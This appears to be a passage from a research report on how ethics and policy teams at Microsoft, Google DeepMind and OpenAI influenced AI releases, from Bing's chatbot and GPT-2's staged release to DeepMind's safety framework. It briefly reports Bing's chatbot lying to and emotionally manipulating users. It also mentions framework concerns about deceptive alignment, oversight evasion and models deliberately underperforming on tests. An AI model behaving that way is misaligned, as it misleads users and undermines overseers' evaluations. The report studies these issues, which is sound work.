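Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. This is plausible, since the company counted about 350 people in its responsible AI community in mid-2023 and more than 400 by the end of the year. But Smith wrote in 2023 that only about a third of the 350 worked on responsible AI full-time. A champion who reports to a product manager may also find it harder to object to a launch than a separate team would. Interview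 studies of ethics staff at other companies describe similar pressures.

The team's last big project, in 2022, was testing Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. A prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images that the testers could hardly tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team warned that this could harm artists financially and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. The team also thought it was ethically suspect to tell users, as OpenAI's terms did, that they fully owned such images.

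The memo proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and set up a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees told Platformer that the company did neither before launching the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes, but in that case it rejected the most specific advice its team gave.

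Blocking artists' names was clearly practical. About a year later, after artists had sued several makers of image generators, OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, the next model behind Bing Image Creator, to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Microsoft's users thus got a version of the safeguard that Microsoft's own staff had recommended, but it came from OpenAI, a supplier.

### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

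Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. The company had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Within days the chatbot was insulting users and lying to them. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Roose wrote that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones.

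Microsoft had reason to expect trouble. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have met the same behaviour months earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models there since late 2020, and that what it learned had helped inform the new Bing. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes, OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush because it feared that a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 would give inaccurate and strange answers.

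A formal safeguard should also have applied. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release or their use in a new product. Microsoft later cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through this process, and noted that the two companies had set up the board well before any law required one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in a New York Times article by Roose, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began testing a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, he said, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

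This was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. The Indian news site Madhyamam says the confirmation came after a New Yorker investigation in 2026. But the Times article already describes the denial as Shaw's initial position, so Microsoft may have changed its account in 2024. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it only informally, after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it.

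The India test is a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. The companies had a rule that they would review such a model before anyone used it, but Microsoft gave the model to the public before the review. This is worse than an ordinary oversight because the board apparently imposed no consequence when it found out, and a product team that can skip a review and still launch learns that the review is optional.

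The Office of Responsible AI isn't solely to blame, since Microsoft and OpenAI shared the board and the responsibility for its failure. Still, Microsoft changed the chatbot within ten days of its launch, after journalists published its strangest conversations. Months of complaints from Indian users had not led to similar changes.

### Cutting off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's 2025 decision on Israel tests more directly whether internal review or outside exposure comes first. Employees had protested for months about the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its reviews had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own computers.

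On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review and gave it to a law firm, Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy, rather than to the Office of Responsible AI. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that on 25 September Microsoft announced it had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services after finding preliminary evidence that supported the reports.

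Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had acted after the Guardian's article. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's rules did matter, though, because its terms of service already prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Once the company had the evidence, it had to either act or openly ignore its own contract. A company with no such rule could have replied that its customers' data was not its concern. Microsoft acted even though that meant withdrawing services from a government customer in wartime.

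This case would have been hard to catch through sensitive-use review, which covers AI systems that Microsoft builds or deploys, usually before release. A customer who rents storage can put anything in it and build the surveillance system on its own. Employees may know more about such a customer than the reviewers do. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI, which might bring the next case to light without press reporting.

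The cut-off may not have disrupted the surveillance much. The unit appears to have moved its recordings out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, well before the cut-off, according to an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials said they had expected Microsoft's decision and had backed up the data.

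## Google and DeepMind: ethics research units and release rules

Google has the clearest case so far of in-house research becoming a company rule. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory Google bought in 2014, proposed that developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and a year later DeepMind adopted a policy that requires such tests. Google's earlier ethics researchers had much less success. In 2020 a manager told one of them to withdraw a paper about the risks of language models, and two weeks later she no longer worked there.

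### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind announced this unit in October 2017, three months after Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving the company 1.6 million patients' records. The unit had taken 18 months to develop, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). Work on it therefore began in about April 2016, the month New Scientist revealed the data deal, so it is hard to tell whether DeepMind wanted ethical advice or needed to show the public that it was taking some.

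Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google in Europe, and the technology consultant Sean Legassick ran the unit. It had eight staff and planned to triple in size within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). It also had outside fellows, whom DeepMind (2017) called "a respected group of independent thinkers". They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey.

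*Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (TechCentral.ie, 2017) lists the unit's five principles, which include openness about funding. DeepMind also promised not to influence the results of studies it commissioned. These promises protected outside academics better than the unit's own researchers, who were ordinary DeepMind employees. The fellows could advise, but they had no stated power over DeepMind's products.

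DeepMind's ethics researchers published mostly on broad questions. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is about whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses the history of colonialism to examine who benefits from AI. Work like this is difficult to connect with any product decision, partly because DeepMind sold almost nothing itself at the time.

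The unit seems to have ended without an announcement. DeepMind stopped using the name and now publishes this kind of research under "Responsibility & Safety". One advantage of the change was that Gabriel and other ethics researchers ended up writing papers with the people who test models, including the paper that led to DeepMind's release rules.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a separate Ethical AI team in Google's main research division. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), they and their colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, called a model card. The card would describe the model's intended uses, its limitations and how well it works for different groups of people. Google and many of its competitors adopted the practice.

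In 2020 Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, encouraged Gebru to think about the possible downsides of large language models. Google's search engine already used one of these models. Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their view that a language model combines words according to how often they occur together, without any grasp of meaning.

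The paper described several risks. Training large models uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most American Reddit users were young men. Nobody can check such large collections of text for abuse. And because the output is fluent, readers may trust it when they shouldn't. Gebru and her co-authors recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document.

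An internal reviewer approved the paper, and the researchers submitted it to a conference. Then a group that included product leaders objected, and a manager two levels above Gebru told her to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. Dean defended the decision in an email to staff, writing that a "cross-functional team" had found that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work that had reduced some of the problems (Fortune, 2020). He also complained that the researchers had submitted the paper before the review was complete.

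Dean had a point about at least one number. The draft cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Dean and colleagues calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high. But the conference's reviewers could have dealt with a disputed estimate. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote at the time that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

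Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned. She told managers that she would set a leaving date unless they met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected to the paper. She also wrote to a group of colleagues, "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Google ended her employment at once. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," Dean wrote in an email that VentureBeat quoted. Gebru replied that she hadn't resigned and had planned to discuss the conditions after her holiday, as ACS, an Australian computing society, reported. By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

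That month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" earlier in the year, and that managers had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone". Google's internal investigation of Gebru's departure lasted three months and, according to the whistleblower organisation AIWI, led to changes in diversity policies. Google announced the changes on the day it fired Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. Research managers also promised a smoother approval process, with a questionnaire to identify risky papers early. This might spare researchers last-minute orders to retract papers, but Google would still decide which papers were too sensitive.

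In this dispute, the product teams influenced the researchers, although an ethics unit is meant to influence product teams. The paper still appeared in March 2021, and the dispute made it far more famous.

The New York Times reported that in March 2023 two Google product reviewers tried to stop the company from releasing Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, because they believed it made false and dangerous statements. Their director edited the risk assessment and later said the edits had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google released Bard that month and called it an "experiment".

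### From a research paper to DeepMind's release rules

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that companies use test results to help decide whether to train or release a model. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at DeepMind, and the others included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model is inclined to do such harm. The paper suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. This standard applies even if the developer expects users to behave responsibly.

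In March 2024 a DeepMind team that included Shevlane published results from such tests on the first Gemini models. The team tested for persuasion, hacking, self-copying and reasoning about the model's own situation, and found no strong dangerous capabilities. On 17 May DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Allan Dafoe, the last-named author of the 2023 paper, was one of three people who announced it.

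This case does well on the first two of the five questions used for other cases. The proposal was specific and public, a matching company policy followed within a year, and some of the same people were involved in both. It is less certain that the proposal led to the policy, because DeepMind also faced outside pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar frameworks in 2023, and the British government had asked the leading developers for their safety policies that autumn. DeepMind published its framework four days before the AI Seoul Summit, where Google and other companies promised to have one.

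The paper may have added to that pressure, since people at both competing companies helped write it. DeepMind would probably have had a framework by 2025 without the paper, but its researchers might not have already known how to carry it out.

### What the current framework kept

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It relies on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. For example, a model reaches the level for biological weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to make severe harm more likely.

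DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to a critical level, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below that level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess the risk and prepare a response. If it reaches the critical level, they must add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can't put the model on general release until "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

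| Proposal in 2023 | Rule in version 3.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, unless the release is small and low-risk | Adopted |
| Test during training, and pause if the results are alarming | Tests on various versions "as appropriate"; further development depends on adequate security | Weakened |
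| Test whether a model is inclined to cause harm | Periodic assessments for models that might evade basic oversight | Partly adopted |
| Have independent outsiders audit the model | Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate" | Weakened |
| Share risk assessments with outsiders | Google aims to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks to public safety | Weakened |
| Test for self-copying and resource-gathering | No separate capability level | Dropped as a category |

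The category in the last row has changed between versions. Version 1.0 had a category for autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0 replaced it with deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might hide its aims from the people overseeing it. Version 3.1 combines that danger with the automation of AI research, so it still covers some of the original concern under a different name.

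If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, DeepMind can continue to develop it without the safeguards it would need for release. It only has to protect the model from theft, and it may judge that protection adequate if it matches what other developers do for similar models.

Some changes made the framework stricter. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm, and recommended better protection against theft by insiders. Google DeepMind announced these levels in a short section added to a 2025 post about version 3.0. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin.

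That section is a single paragraph and names no body that can stop a release. Version 2.0 gave examples, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). Outsiders now have less information about whether Dafoe's team, a product executive or a lawyer makes the final decision.

### The allowance for other companies' models

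When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk.

A hypothetical example shows why this is both reasonable and worrying. Suppose 100 people want help with a serious cyberattack, and a competitor has already released a poorly protected model that helps 90 of them succeed. If Google then releases an equally poorly protected model that helps 90% of the remaining ten, it adds 9 successful attackers, for a total of 99. Without the competitor, Google's model would have added 90 with the same safeguards.

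If Google improves its safeguards until its model helps only 10% of those who try it, the total falls from 99 to 91, which is hardly worth much expense. If the competitor does the same, the total falls to 19. Google DeepMind similarly argues in the framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. But the competitor can use the same allowance and cite Google's model as its reason for not improving. The 2023 proposal judged a model by what it could do, so a competitor's weak safeguards couldn't make the test easier to pass.

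### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had used the same word two years earlier for Bard, which was also open to the public.

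Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Companies had agreed at the White House to report on the safety of significant new models, and at Seoul to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager".

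Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow. The company explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that it publishes one detailed report per model family, after general release. Google published the fuller report in late June, about three months after the public got access to the model.

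The promises set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept to their wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on a model, and calling the model experimental didn't reduce what they could do with it. The delay also mattered because Google's full report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the framework's alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level. DeepMind's staff had done the testing that the framework required, but the framework didn't oblige Google to publish the result when it released the model.

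In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google confirmed it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release, though it said other outside experts had tested it. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment clearly so that it could no longer postpone its reports by calling a public model a preview (Fortune, 2025).

### Gemini 4

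Google's practice had changed a great deal by the time it released Gemini 4. In November 2025 it published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. On 30 September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). People who defend computer systems got the model first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026).

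General access followed on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, compared with six in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The report covers each risk in the framework, includes independent outside testing, and considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

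The report also shows how much depends on Google's own judgement. One critical level applies to a model that has already made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past. Google found that its AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly, although AI had automated parts of the work. Only Google has the internal records to support that finding, and the framework gives no number for "substantially". A company could also be well into such an acceleration before it was sure.

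The staged release is the best sign that safety work now affects when Google launches a model. It delayed wider sales by 13 days in a very competitive market. But IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) noted that Google was waiting for performance tests as well as safety tests, so some of the delay may have been for ordinary product work.

Legal requirements are a strong alternative explanation for the longer report. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they govern it, and report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. Google has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a "safety and security" report on each of the most capable models. The short governance section in version 3.1 looks very much like a response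 to the California requirement.

Kavukcuoglu announced another Gemini 4 model on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Under the framework, if Google treats a model as a new version of one it has assessed, it must repeat the full assessment only if it finds a material increase in capability that could undermine its earlier conclusion about risk.

### The pledge against weapons and surveillance

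In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose breached international law or human rights. The list was much more specific than Tencent's principles, and an outsider could check a contract against it.

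Google removed the list on 4 February 2025 and replaced it with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and consistency with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google can now accept a weapons contract that it considers lawful and well supervised. Manyika, by then a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, announced the new principles and wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

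DeepMind published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework the same day. The framework covers what other people might do with a dangerous model and what the model might do by itself. It has no rule about which customers Google should refuse, so DeepMind's researchers could strengthen every test in it without affecting a military sale.

There is no public sign that any research unit had a say in removing the pledge. Manyika had once been an independent fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society, but he signed the announcement as a Google executive. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts and create a body to prevent military uses in future. According to Time, they had received no meaningful response by that August. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were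 trying to join a union, partly because of the abandoned pledge.

Google made the pledge in 2018 in response to employee protest, when it had little military business to lose. Protest was not enough to keep the pledge in place in 2025, when governments were spending heavily on AI and competitors such as OpenAI were already taking defence work.

### What DeepMind's researchers may publish

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made its publication review stricter. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing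 its parent company's "transformer papers" today, according to an extract that Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduced. (Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.)

The article's other claims matter more for safety than a six-month delay to protect a trade secret, which is normal business practice. Former staff said DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, and had stopped one paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe. They also said it had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI.

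DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it did not block papers about security weaknesses. Both sides may be right, because a company can publish a lot of safety research and still suppress the few papers that would embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind does this, because they have no list of rejected papers.

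Managers can also decide what researchers study. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported (as summarised by PYMNTS) that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its papers on AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, as Google overhauled its research strategy. A company that can reassign such prominent scientists can presumably also change what a small ethics team works on.

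Google still employs researchers who study AI's effects on society. Some work in DeepMind's responsibility and safety groups, and Manyika's division has included a "technology and society" group. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) presented a method for testing commercial models in a cryptographically secure environment. In a double-blind test, the developer can't see the questions and train the model on them, and the tester can't copy the model. William Isaac, who helped write *Decolonial AI* in 2020, is now working on a tool that could check the company's safety claims. If an outside organisation uses it to test Gemini and controls its own results, DeepMind's publication review won't apply to the findings.

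## OpenAI: policy and economic research teams

In February 2019, OpenAI held back a language model because people might misuse it. Its policy staff helped make the decision, which remains the clearest case of such staff shaping one of the company's releases. OpenAI has never had a lasting policy institute. Its policy researchers worked in a succession of teams, and the last, AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024. The company kept its economists, but a year later people close to their team accused it of discouraging unwelcome findings.

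### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue them for paragraphs in fairly coherent prose, which earlier models did poorly. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company published only the smallest of four versions and called the decision an experiment.

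In May the company named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the training code, the data and the larger versions |
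| May | 355 million | Shared the two largest versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

Jack Clark, the policy director, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, co-wrote the February announcement with five others. Brundage was also first author on a 2018 report, written with academics at Oxford and Cambridge, that asked whether researchers should delay publishing some findings for security reasons. Soon after that report, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety concerns. The idea of limiting publication for safety or security reasons was therefore public a year before the company acted on it.

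The best account of the decision comes from *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis Shevlane wrote before the DeepMind paper on extreme risks. It draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, who appear under pseudonyms. They said that employees experimented with the model during 2018 and discussed it with other people, some of whom urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections. That winter a senior member of staff got it to write convincing fake news about Brexit and posted the results for colleagues, who became much more worried. Google researchers then published a post about a related model and mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the ordinary way, so they wanted to present their own approach first.

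Fear of misuse was only part of the motive for withholding the model, which the same senior employee told Shevlane was also "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, the employee said, and researchers wouldn't be ready when it mattered unless they started to change their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke.

### What the monitoring found

OpenAI's partners tested some of its fears about GPT-2. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

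By November, OpenAI had found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The company said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The process worked as intended here, since evidence about one version influenced the decision about the next.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, including for white supremacists and jihadists. OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, although the company thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a detector also misclassified 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts as machine-generated. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still wrongly flag 1,000.

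OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Shevlane estimated that the staged release of GPT-2 delayed malicious users by about four to seven months and called it a partial success. Holding back a model achieves little if someone else publishes an equivalent. Several research groups copied OpenAI's caution, but two graduate students at Brown University put a model of the same size online in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. A senior OpenAI employee admitted that these models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2.

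Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and planned to release it. His version was much weaker than GPT-2, but nobody knew that yet. Clark called him and described the potential for disinformation, which swayed him slightly. Leahy changed his mind immediately after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, told him that releasing this model probably wouldn't do much harm, but that the habit of waiting would matter for later, more dangerous models.

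OpenAI's policy staff failed to persuade Leahy with the argument about misuse that the company had stressed in public. An outsider persuaded him with the argument about norms. Google had given Leahy free computing, which he valued at about $43,000, under a programme that promoted Google's hardware.

### Was it publicity?

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. The Next Web quoted one who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew had. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning researchers often saw hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the effort. Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to avoid because a laboratory warning that a model has a new and dangerous ability has to claim that it has built something new, which is also how researchers claim credit.

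The critics were partly right, because OpenAI's staff did want attention and succeeded in starting the argument they wanted about publishing. But a company interested only in marketing would have had little reason to pay for nine months of studies and then give the model away. Letting reporters try a demonstration was safe but is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have given the same access just as safely to independent researchers, who could have checked its claims.

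Other critics thought OpenAI meant well but doubted its approach. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding the model mainly slowed work on countermeasures, since large models were the best tools for recognising their own output. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model in stages, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

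GPT-2 is stronger evidence that policy staff can influence a product than most of the cases at other companies. The people who had raised the idea of a delay helped to carry it out, no law required it, and OpenAI expected its main competitor to do the opposite. The weakness of the evidence is that OpenAI had no business selling GPT-2, so the delay damaged its standing with other researchers but lost it hardly any revenue. The direct safety benefit was probably small too, as the model was less dangerous than some had feared.

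Staged release outlasted the worry about GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended it, but that it depends on security. When Stability AI tried a version of it with an image generator in 2022, someone leaked the model within 12 days.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI (artificial general intelligence) to arrive in a sudden leap. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the objections of Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then. He said that none of the reasoning had assumed a sudden leap, and that releasing a model in stages while learning from each stage was exactly what OpenAI now recommended.

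Shevlane's interviews support Brundage on the main point. Staff treated GPT-2 as practice for later models, but practising makes sense whether progress is sudden or steady. The disagreement matters because a company that remembers its early caution as a mistake will probably demand more proof of danger next time. Brundage feared that OpenAI was creating a rule that it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent harm.

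### AGI Readiness

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a researcher on the policy team and then as head of policy research. In his last role there, senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised executives and the board. Fortune (2024) described his team's job as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society prepare for AGI.

On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he would leave that Friday and that the team would close. He credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested them. Both practices affect products much more directly than a position paper does, because external testers can find faults before release and outsiders can check what a system card reports.

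However, they don't show how often a fault delayed a launch, and Brundage gave no example of such a delay. There was also no stated requirement to follow his team's advice. Other bodies, such as the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft, were responsible for formal review.

Brundage gave several connected reasons for leaving, including publication review. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people checked its output from different angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

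He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about colleagues one sees every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. He had tried to be fair but was sure some bias remained. This is an unusual admission from someone who ran an in-house policy team, and it applies equally to the teams at other companies.

His final reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed and where the gaps were, and he expected to have more effect on the rest of the world from outside the company. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't find this controversial.

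Brundage wrote the post, which is friendly to OpenAI, while he was still an employee, and he thanked the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, for comments on drafts. This makes his praise somewhat less reliable and gives more weight to his complaint about publishing, which remained after they read drafts. Business Insider reported that his parting message to colleagues also mentioned a feeling among staff that "speaking up has big costs".

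The economic research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, was part of AGI Readiness until shortly before the closure, when it moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The company moved the remaining staff to other teams, and Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Some of the work may well have continued, but nobody else clearly took over the job of telling the board whether the company was ready for AGI.

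Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had also dissolved Superalignment, a technical group that studied the long-term risks of very powerful AI, after both its leaders left. According to Nolan, about six people familiar with the group said OpenAI never gave it the promised 20% of computing power. If they were right, this was a plain case of policy–practice decoupling, easy to see because OpenAI had promised a specific figure.

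OpenAI offered Brundage's next venture money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review what the venture published. He had not decided at the time whether to accept. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to *Miles Brundage* (Lawfare).

### The economists' dispute

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. WIRED cited four anonymous sources, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this guardedness had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving.

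Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* attributes his departure to frustration with limits on what the team could publish. He declined to comment to WIRED and has since joined the model evaluator METR.

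Kwon replied to the concerns in an internal memo, writing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but wasn't only a research institution. He added that because OpenAI put AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" and to "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

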